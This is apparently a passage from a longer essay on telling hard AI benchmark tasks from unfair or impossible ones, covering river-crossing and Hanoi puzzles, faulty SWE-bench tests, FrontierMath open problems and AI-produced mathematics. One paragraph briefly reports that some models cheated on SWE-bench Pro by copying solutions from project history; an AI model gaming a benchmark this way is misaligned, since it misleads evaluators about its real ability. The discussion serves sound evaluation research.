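Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, reaches the same limit by listing the positions the group can reach. With six pairs and a boat that holds three, there are only 17, counting actors and agents without telling individuals apart, and none of them has everyone across. These puzzles therefore have no solution, like the magic square whose lines must sum to 16, and a judge could have proved this beforehand with pencil and paper.

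Readers disagreed about how many people the boat held in the Apple researchers' puzzles, and some thought it held three whenever there were more than two pairs. Both the original paper and the revised one use a two-person boat for two or three pairs and a three-person boat for more. The 11 crossings for three pairs fit these sizes, because a three-person boat would need only five. So only the puzzles with up to five pairs could be solved.

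Lawsen also wrote that the models had received zero for correctly recognising that a puzzle was unsolvable, but gave no example of a model doing so. A model that did would have failed, because the instructions asked how the group should cross and the checker accepted only a list of moves.

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited their analysis to puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They replied that this didn't affect their main finding, because most of the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs. This is a fair reply, because three pairs can cross in a boat that holds two. Including impossible puzzles made the models' record look worse, but it doesn't explain why they failed the solvable ones.

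Lawsen's other main objection concerned the Tower of Hanoi, where n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disc solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disc solution about 82,000. The models could write no more than 64,000 tokens, so they couldn't write out a solution for more than 12 discs. Shojaee and colleagues removed those larger sizes as well. But the models had begun to fail at seven or eight discs, which need only 127 or 255 moves, so the limit can't explain those failures.

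Lawsen suggested that the models had chosen to stop. One had written, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". In a small trial, several models did very well when Lawsen asked them to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. This is good evidence that they knew the method, though carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake is a different ability.

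### The same test with solvable puzzles

In July 2025 a team in Madrid repeated two of the experiments (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*). They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro river-crossing puzzles with 2 to 100 pairs and boats that held two, three or four. They used only combinations that the rule allows and ran each one ten times.

Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs in a boat for three, especially five. So the number of pairs is a poor guide to difficulty. Five pairs is the most that can be ferried across in a boat for three, which leaves very few ways to succeed.

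For the Tower of Hanoi, the team avoided long answers by asking for only a few moves at a time and starting each request where the last one ended. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, struggling from four discs and often making legal moves that shifted discs back and forth without progress.

The original finding about the Tower of Hanoi therefore held up, at least for models of that generation. The observation that models put less effort into puzzles they can't solve partly held up. Gemini used fewer tokens per request once the stack was too tall for it, although the two copies working together kept going. The claim that models fail at river crossing as the number of pairs grows did not hold up.

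The river-crossing result is weaker evidence of the models' ability than it sounds. The team had to use a bigger boat to make the large puzzles solvable, but that boat also makes them easy, because the solver can repeat "two pairs over, one pair back" until everyone is across. Gemini was also a different model from the ones that had failed at three pairs, so its success doesn't show that a faulty test caused their failures. Even a perfect record in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 75%.

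It is also easy to reintroduce the impossible puzzles by mistake. In their discussion, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues say that groups of more than five pairs with a three-person boat have more solutions than smaller groups, but under the rule they state themselves, these larger groups have no solution.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) later found collapses on nine kinds of puzzle with newer models, including GPT-5 Pro. They locate a "reasoning collapse" at the puzzle size where the success rate falls most steeply. But if a kind of puzzle becomes impossible at a certain size, every solver's success rate falls steeply there. River crossing becomes impossible at six pairs if the boat stays the same size, and satisfiability, another of the nine, can too. If a setter keeps adding conditions to random satisfiability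 puzzles without adding variables, almost none will have a solution, so the setter has to build one in or accept "impossible" as an answer.

Success rates can also fall steeply when every puzzle is sound. Utsho and colleagues point out that a solver that gets each move right with probability p gets all L moves right with probability of about p^L. If p stays at 0.99, the solver succeeds 73% of the time with five Hanoi discs, 28% with seven and 8% with eight. Yet they treat an abrupt fall as a sign that a model is matching patterns rather than reasoning, which their formula gives little reason to believe.

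### Software tests that rejected working code

The river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Every task in the most widely used tests of programming ability came with a solution, but the checkers often rejected others that were just as good.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed. Its own fix must pass hidden tests, including those that accompanied the human programmer's fix. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers check 1,699 of these tasks for unfairness, three to a task, and published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that passed.

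That review missed a lot. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit, published in February, of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow and insisted on details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description. A working fix that called the function anything else, or did without it, failed.
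- In 26 tasks the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the human programmer had repaired three at once, and the tests checked all three.
- The other seven had assorted faults.

The 59.4% is a share of the 138 tasks that a strong model often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks were 16.4% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, so the true share of faulty tasks in the benchmark could be higher.

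Narrow tests, like the checker that accepts only the magic square in the setter's notes, make the solver guess what the setter had in mind. Wide tests do too. A more intelligent solver has an advantage only if the surrounding code contains clues.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the name from the software's release notes. Every model OpenAI checked could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. So a pass on a faulty puzzle can be evidence that the solver had already seen the answer.

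OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. The next day, the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks. The most common fault was lenient tests, which barely checked whether the code did what the task required. In one task, the tests required a wrong answer. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so an operator called "is not one of" should have returned "true", but the tests accepted only "false". A solver could pass only by reproducing the original programmer's mistake.

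OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026 according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then investigated these and confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of the total). A separate review by five engineers per task confirmed 249 (34.1%). One task's description asked for a single space where the hidden test expected two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

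OpenAI's count of broken tasks includes some with lenient tests, so a broken task isn't always unfair to the solver. In eight months the best result on the 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 tasks. The agents' count leaves 531 sound tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count.

Lenient tests probably explain only some of these passes, since the agents counted them as the main fault in about 30 tasks and the engineers in 69. Some models may have guessed hidden requirements correctly, and others cheated. The Decoder reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June because some models were copying the correct solution from the project's recorded history.

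### When failure counts against the puzzle

OpenAI found so many faults in SWE-bench Verified partly because it examined tasks that solvers had failed. As solvers improve, they pass more of the sound tasks, so faulty ones make up a growing share of their remaining failures.

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and 10 of them are so faulty that nobody can pass. If a solver passes a share s of the 90 sound tasks, then it fails 90 × (1 − s) sound tasks and all 10 faulty ones. The share of its failures that are the puzzle's fault is

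10 / (10 + 90 × (1 − s))

| Success on sound tasks | Average score out of 100 | Sound tasks failed | Faulty tasks failed | Share of failures due to faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 80% | 72 | 18 | 10 | 36% |
| 90% | 81 | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| 95% | 85.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 69% |
| 99% | 89.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 92% |

A task that the weakest of these solvers fails is probably sound, but if the strongest fails one, the odds are about 11 to 1 that the task is faulty. The scores also reflect little of the difference between good solvers. A solver that improves from 95% to 99% on sound tasks eliminates four-fifths of its genuine failures, but its score rises by less than four points.

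A judge who applies this calculation to a superintelligence should not blame the puzzle for every failure, because the calculation depends on three things the judge may not know.

Whether a failure is more likely to be the solver's fault or the puzzle's depends on how many tasks are faulty. If one task in 100 is faulty and a solver gets 99% of the sound ones right, any failure is about equally likely to be the solver's fault or the puzzle's.

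It also treats all sound tasks as equally hard. Suppose the solver can't do five of the 90 however often it tries. Even if it passes the other 85, it fails 15 tasks in total, and a third of those failures are due to its own limits. The audit of SWE-bench Verified found no serious fault in 56 of the 138 tasks, although o3 had struggled with them too. A solver's average success rate is least informative about the hardest tasks in a set, and no success rate exists for a puzzle unlike any other.

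Finally, the solver has to try. A model that stops listing moves because the list is getting long fails a sound puzzle that it might have been able to solve.

A strong solver's failure is a good reason to inspect the puzzle, but somebody still has to find the fault, or a developer could explain away any bad result. Lawsen could point to a proof, and OpenAI's engineers to a line in the tests that required "get_annotation".

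Inspecting only failures can't reveal a checker that is too easy to satisfy. That may be why the audit of SWE-bench Verified, which selected tasks that a model had often failed, reported tests that were too strict, while the random sample of SWE-bench Pro turned up mostly lenient ones.

The essay *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, July 2026) offers some ways to tell a hard task from an unfair one. If several failed attempts arrive at the same wrong answer, the answer key may be wrong. If a small hint raises the pass rate from very low to very high, the task was probably testing whether the solver knew one fact. The setter can also deliberately add hints, and even name the method to use. If the solver then passes, the difficulty was in choosing the method. If it still fails, the setter should examine the checker next.

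### A solution or a convincing argument

Bercovich also wants setters to catch faulty tasks before anyone attempts them. Each task must be verifiable, well specified, solvable, difficult, realistic, judged by its outcome, and robust. A robust task behaves the same over time and on any adequate computer. To show that a task is solvable, the setter must supply a solution or "a convincing argument that it is solvable". Someone who knew exactly what to do must also be able to finish within the time and resource limits.

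This rule would have excluded the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Someone trying to write down a solution would have got stuck, and looking for an argument that one exists would have led them to the proof that none does. The rule would also have excluded the Hanoi puzzles whose solutions were too long for the models to write.

Requiring setters to supply a solution would not have helped SWE-bench much, because every task already had one that passed the tests. The human programmer's fix passed the "get_annotation" tests because it contained a function of that name. A setter's solution shows that the checker accepts at least one answer, but not that a solver could have worked out what the checker required.

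Two of Bercovich's other requirements deal with this better. The first is that a task be well specified, meaning that two experts who read only the description should write checkers that accept the same answers. Neither would have thought to test for "get_annotation". This check is especially useful to a weak judge, because it doesn't require solving the puzzle. The second is that the setter give a complete path from the instructions to the accepted answer, using only what the solver has. The human fix fails this requirement where the programmer makes up a name.

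But the demand for a complete path is much stricter than the rule about solvability, because a setter who can meet it can solve the puzzle. Bercovich also wants every task reviewed by someone who could solve it, and is suspicious of an encryption task whose author simply knows the key. These precautions are sensible when the solver is roughly as capable as a human expert. For a superintelligence, they would rule out nearly every puzzle that might challenge it, including factoring the product of two large secret primes.

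The rule's remaining option is the convincing argument. A record of the two primes proves that the factoring puzzle has an answer but, as with any planted solution, it doesn't prove that a solver starting from the product could find it. The time limit in Bercovich's rule doesn't address this, because it applies to someone who already knows what to do. For a puzzle beyond every human, the setter also needs an argument that the search would fit within the limits, which the rule doesn't require.

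## Problems set without a known solution

Some setters choose problems that nobody has solved, with no argument that a solution exists. Solvers can't have memorised the answers, and the test can stay hard even for solvers more capable than the setters. But the setters have to accept that some of the problems may be impossible.

### Open problems with a checker

The research group Epoch AI launched a test of this kind, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in July 2026. *About FrontierMath* explains that working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of three (Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik) decides which are notable enough. Even at the lowest of four levels, a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution to a problem at the highest level would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

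Each problem also needs a verifier, so Epoch looks for problems that ask for a definite object that is too rare to find by brute force but easy to check. One example is a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 table in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians conjecture that such a table exists for every size that is a multiple of four, and 668 was the smallest for which nobody had found one. A computer can check a proposed table in about a second by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows, but it can't try every possible table because there are more than 10^134,000 of them.

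Epoch tests its verifiers on solved variants of the problems. For the Hadamard problem, such a variant could be a smaller table. A few verifiers accept strong evidence in place of proof. For example, mathematicians believe that factoring certain large numbers within a set time would require a general breakthrough, so a solver that produces the factors in time has very probably made one.

These verifiers can usually confirm a solution but not a proof that none exists. If there were no Hadamard matrix of order 668, a solver might be able to prove it, but it would have no matrix to submit. Epoch doesn't judge such proofs itself. If mathematicians accept one, Epoch will credit the AI system that found it, or remove the problem if the work was mainly human. This is fairer than the river-crossing test, where a model that recognised an impossible puzzle would have failed.

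Combining very rough guesses about each problem, Epoch estimates that very likely at least 10% of the problems are unsolvable, and probably less than 40%. In a set of 50, that would be between 5 and 20 problems, so a perfect solver might stop at 30 or at 45. Some of the objects to be found may not exist, and others may be too large for a computer to check. Litt writes in the editors' commentary that "we'll never know when the benchmark is saturated". If a model solved 35 problems and then made no further progress, a judge couldn't tell whether the remaining 15 were too hard for that model or impossible for any solver.

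A single failure is even weaker evidence. Epoch gives each model four attempts at a problem, with up to a million output tokens per attempt. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail all four about two-thirds of the time.

### Problems dropped and problems solved

Epoch AI keeps a public log of changes to the test and has often revised its judgements. It expanded the set to 50 problems on 31 July 2026. On 16 September it dropped one that asked for a counterexample to a conjecture about "stretched Littlewood-Richardson coefficients", a family of numbers that arises in algebra. Nobody had proved the conjecture, but Epoch had become less confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the verifier to check.

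Epoch withdrew two other problems in July because their verifiers didn't detect correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find a method of telling whether a knot can be undone if its string may pass through itself once. The other was to find a surface with many singularities, points where it isn't smooth. A month earlier, Epoch had noted that the verifier for the surface problem couldn't yet handle one type of solution. Until the withdrawal, a solver could have answered either problem correctly and still failed, just as working code failed the "get_annotation" tests. The tests on solved variants hadn't prevented this.

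Two problems turned out to have solutions. On 11 August Epoch marked the M23 problem as solved. The task was to find an equation whose solutions have exactly the 10,200,960 symmetries in the Mathieu group M23. The next day Epoch marked the Hadamard problem as solved, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude. Epoch at first credited the M23 solution to humans, although they had worked with AI and one of them said the contributions were practically impossible to separate. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was essential but didn't work alone.

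These two problems are now known to be solvable, which matters more for judging solvability than who deserves the credit. Readers can use the log to confirm that problems were fair, but rarely that one was impossible, because a solution settles the question permanently and a failed attempt provides little evidence either way.

The editors are also cautious about difficulty. Romik calls a problem's open status an honest signal of how hard it is, but Bloom points out that mathematicians have often misjudged difficulty, only for someone to find a short, elegant proof. A problem may be open because many good mathematicians failed to solve it, or because only a few tried and used the wrong method. Bloom thinks some of the problems may be solved with clever brute force and obscure ideas already in the literature. Litt likewise expects a run of "easy" solutions followed by a lull. Epoch has already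 removed two problems because they were less significant than it had thought, one of them after deciding that no solution would be worth publishing.

### Four thousand problems and 372 families of results

OpenAI ran a much larger experiment in the autumn of 2026. It posed about 4,000 research problems to an unreleased model, and on 6 October it published 722 papers in 372 families. A family can contain a main result and its companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time.

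According to thezvi (2026), OpenAI's prompt told the model that even if a problem was "open", "the intention is that you should resolve it". This resembled the puzzle-maker's promise, but OpenAI could not promise that the problem could be solved, since nobody had a solution.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed the release four days later. By OpenAI's account, the model had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The program Lean had checked a complete proof for 42%. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

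The results also went beyond what Romik expected. In his commentary for Epoch, he had predicted that for at least a year, AI breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. Leech and colleagues counted counterexamples in only 21% of the 372, and one of the most important proofs was 199 pages long.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, which Leech and colleagues compare with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. But the 9.3% isn't a plain success rate. Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff selected the results they considered especially important and then grouped them into families. The model may have solved other problems that they left out, but some of the 372 are only partial solutions.

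Even with an exact success rate, a judge couldn't work out how many of the problems were solvable, because the same number of successes is possible whether or not some problems are impossible. Suppose for simplicity that the model solved exactly 372 of the 4,000 problems. If all of them had solutions, it solved 9.3% of the solvable ones. If 10% were impossible, it solved 10.3% of the solvable ones, and if 40% were impossible, 15.5%.

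OpenAI's set probably has a smaller share of impossible problems than Epoch's, because OpenAI could accept either a proof or a disproof. If a conjecture is true, a solver that has to find a counterexample will fail, but one that has to settle the conjecture can prove it instead. A problem that accepts either answer is impossible only if the axioms are too weak to settle it, or if the shortest proof is too long for any solver to write. It may also be unfair for other reasons, such as a mistake in the wording.

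Hindustan Times (2026) points out that OpenAI has not said which problems the model failed. A list wouldn't prove that any of them were impossible, but mathematicians could use it to find badly worded problems and to track which ones somebody solved later. Each later solution would show that the model had failed at a solvable problem, and with enough of these, a judge could estimate how often that happens.

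The list would also need to state how long the model spent on each problem. The average of three hours is for the problems it solved. In September the same model had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing liquids and gases. If OpenAI had stopped it after ten hours, that problem would have been on the list of failures. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company didn't release computing times for individual problems, although its advisory group of mathematicians had recommended doing so.

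The same gap had appeared in the summer, when OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news of how many other problems the company had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* compared this to a lottery winner who mentions the price of the winning ticket but not of the losing ones. The expert added that the missing information doesn't make the proofs less valuable. But anyone judging whether a new problem is within the model's reach needs to know about the failed attempts too.

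Epoch AI designed its test partly to provide this missing "denominator". It chose the problems publicly and in advance, so anyone can see which ones remain unsolved. But in June it stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its website.

### What mathematicians expect

When nobody can prove that a problem is solvable, a setter can ask what experts believe, as Epoch does. Epoch leaves out problems that most mathematicians think have no solution, such as finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. It may include problems on which opinion is divided, especially important ones. One of its problems amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. Under that conjecture, if a four-dimensional shape can be stretched and bent into a sphere, it can also be turned into one smoothly.

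The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the points where the zeta function equals zero. The positions of these points, called zeros, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis is that all the zeros lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. One other zero off the line would disprove it, and Romik notes that a disproof would have met Epoch's requirement for a checkable answer.

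Epoch was right to exclude it, because a solver would have been looking for a counterexample that doesn't exist. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, and other mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs the next day. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the conclusion didn't surprise mathematicians, who had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true.

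The timing did surprise the experts. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. In October OpenAI's model had proved a weaker statement, that there are no zeros in part of the region where they might have been. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. The experts therefore knew which puzzle had a solution, "prove it" or "refute it", but badly misjudged how soon anyone could solve it.

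Expert opinion was less reliable about what algorithms can do. The method taught in schools takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured in 1971 that n log n steps would be enough, and Harvey and van der Hoeven confirmed this with an algorithm in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. The French research organisation CNRS then said the remaining task was to prove that no quicker method exists. No such proof is possible, because OpenAI's October release included a quicker method. Aaronson (2026) gives its running time in *The Mathocalypse* as n(log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". If the methods were otherwise equal, this would save less than one step in a trillion even on numbers with 10^80 digits. But if a setter had asked in September for any improvement on n log n, most experts would have called the puzzle impossible.

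They would probably have said the same about a request for a much faster way to solve 3-SAT. Computer scientists generally accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that one of them, Daniel Lokshtanov, said disproving it could make about 50 of his papers irrelevant or in need of re-examination.

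Experts can also expect a solution where there isn't one. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the ordinary way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. By 2024 researchers had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.371, and a well-known conjecture was that it could be brought as close to 2 as anyone liked. OpenAI reached 2.25 in October 2026. iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that on 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better. A month earlier, a puzzle that asked for an exponent of 2.1 would have looked hard but reasonable, but by this proof it has no solution. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun has claimed that the best exponent is 2. The two claims can't both be right. Lean, a program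 that checks proofs, has checked OpenAI's proof for methods that don't use division.

Surprises like these attract attention, so they don't show how often experts are wrong. The October release also confirmed some common beliefs, including that random choices give no extra power to programs with very little memory, which Aaronson says nobody had seriously doubted. But it also answered a question he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007 about building quantum operations with the help of an oracle, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

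Consensus can be wrong for a long time because it influences what people try. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place n points on a flat surface. He conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model found a counterexample about 80 years later. Bloom, who reviewed its work, observed that most people who had worked on the problem shared Erdős's belief and so had concentrated on proving it (Marcus, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*). Eighty years without a counterexample is much weaker evidence that none exists if few people were looking for one.

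A human can also overturn such a belief. Quanta Magazine's *Undergraduate Upends a 40-Year-Old Data Science Conjecture* (2025) describes how Andrew Krapivin, a student at Rutgers University, invented a faster kind of hash table, a common way of storing data. If a table is 99% full, a program adding an item may have to look in about 100 places before it finds a free one. In 1985 the computer scientist Andrew Yao argued that a large class of hash tables could do no better. Krapivin didn't know about Yao's conjecture when he disproved it. His former professor, who knew how thoroughly others had studied hash tables, at first thought the invention was too good to be true.

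A judge who consults experts should therefore ask what their belief is based on. Mathematicians had reasons to believe the Riemann hypothesis that didn't depend on anyone's failure to disprove it. Computers had checked trillions of zeros, and mathematicians had proved a version of the hypothesis for a different number system. Evidence of this kind can still mislead, as it did with the Mertens conjecture, but it doesn't get weaker when the solver is more capable. By contrast, the belief that nobody could multiply in fewer than n log n steps seems to have been based largely on humans' failure to find a faster method, and a superintelligence may search much better than humans.

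### Puzzles whose setters must have an answer

A setter who must first produce a solution doesn't need to rely on expert opinion, as in the mathematical duels of 16th-century Italy. Niccolò Tartaglia's victory in a famous duel against Antonio Maria Fior showed that Tartaglia had a general method for cubic equations before any was public.

In the modern version, Henniger and Poesia ran 918 duels of 14 rounds each between language models, which set 12,852 puzzles in total. The setter's own solution failed for 28.2% of them, often because of an arithmetic slip or a misunderstanding of how Python works. These puzzles may still have had solutions, but the opponents never had to attempt them. The opponent solved 55.6% of all the puzzles. The remaining puzzles, about one in six, had a confirmed solution, but the opponent failed to solve them.

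The puzzles became harder during a duel because each model could see which of its earlier puzzles the opponent had solved. Opponents solved 594 of the 918 puzzles set in the first round and 490 of those set in the last.

A model with a solution in its notes couldn't always find one again without them. When Henniger and Poesia gave the setters their own puzzles without the notes, for 5% of the valid puzzles neither the setter nor the opponent found a solution. The verifier had already accepted an answer to each of these puzzles, so all of them were solvable. The setters had presumably chosen the answers first and built the puzzles around them.

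This lets setters pose puzzles they can't solve themselves, but mostly of one kind. The strongest setters favoured hashing and cryptography. Three other models that attempted all the puzzles solved 45% of those that involved cryptography, compared with 94% of those about rearranging or adding up digits. A more capable solver may not do much better on the hardest cryptographic puzzles, since a good scrambling function is supposed to leave no pattern to find.

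Research problems are different because the setter usually has no answer to start from. Before August 2026, a model in one of these duels could have written a verifier for a Hadamard matrix of order 668 in a few lines of Python, but it would have lost the round because it had no matrix to submit.
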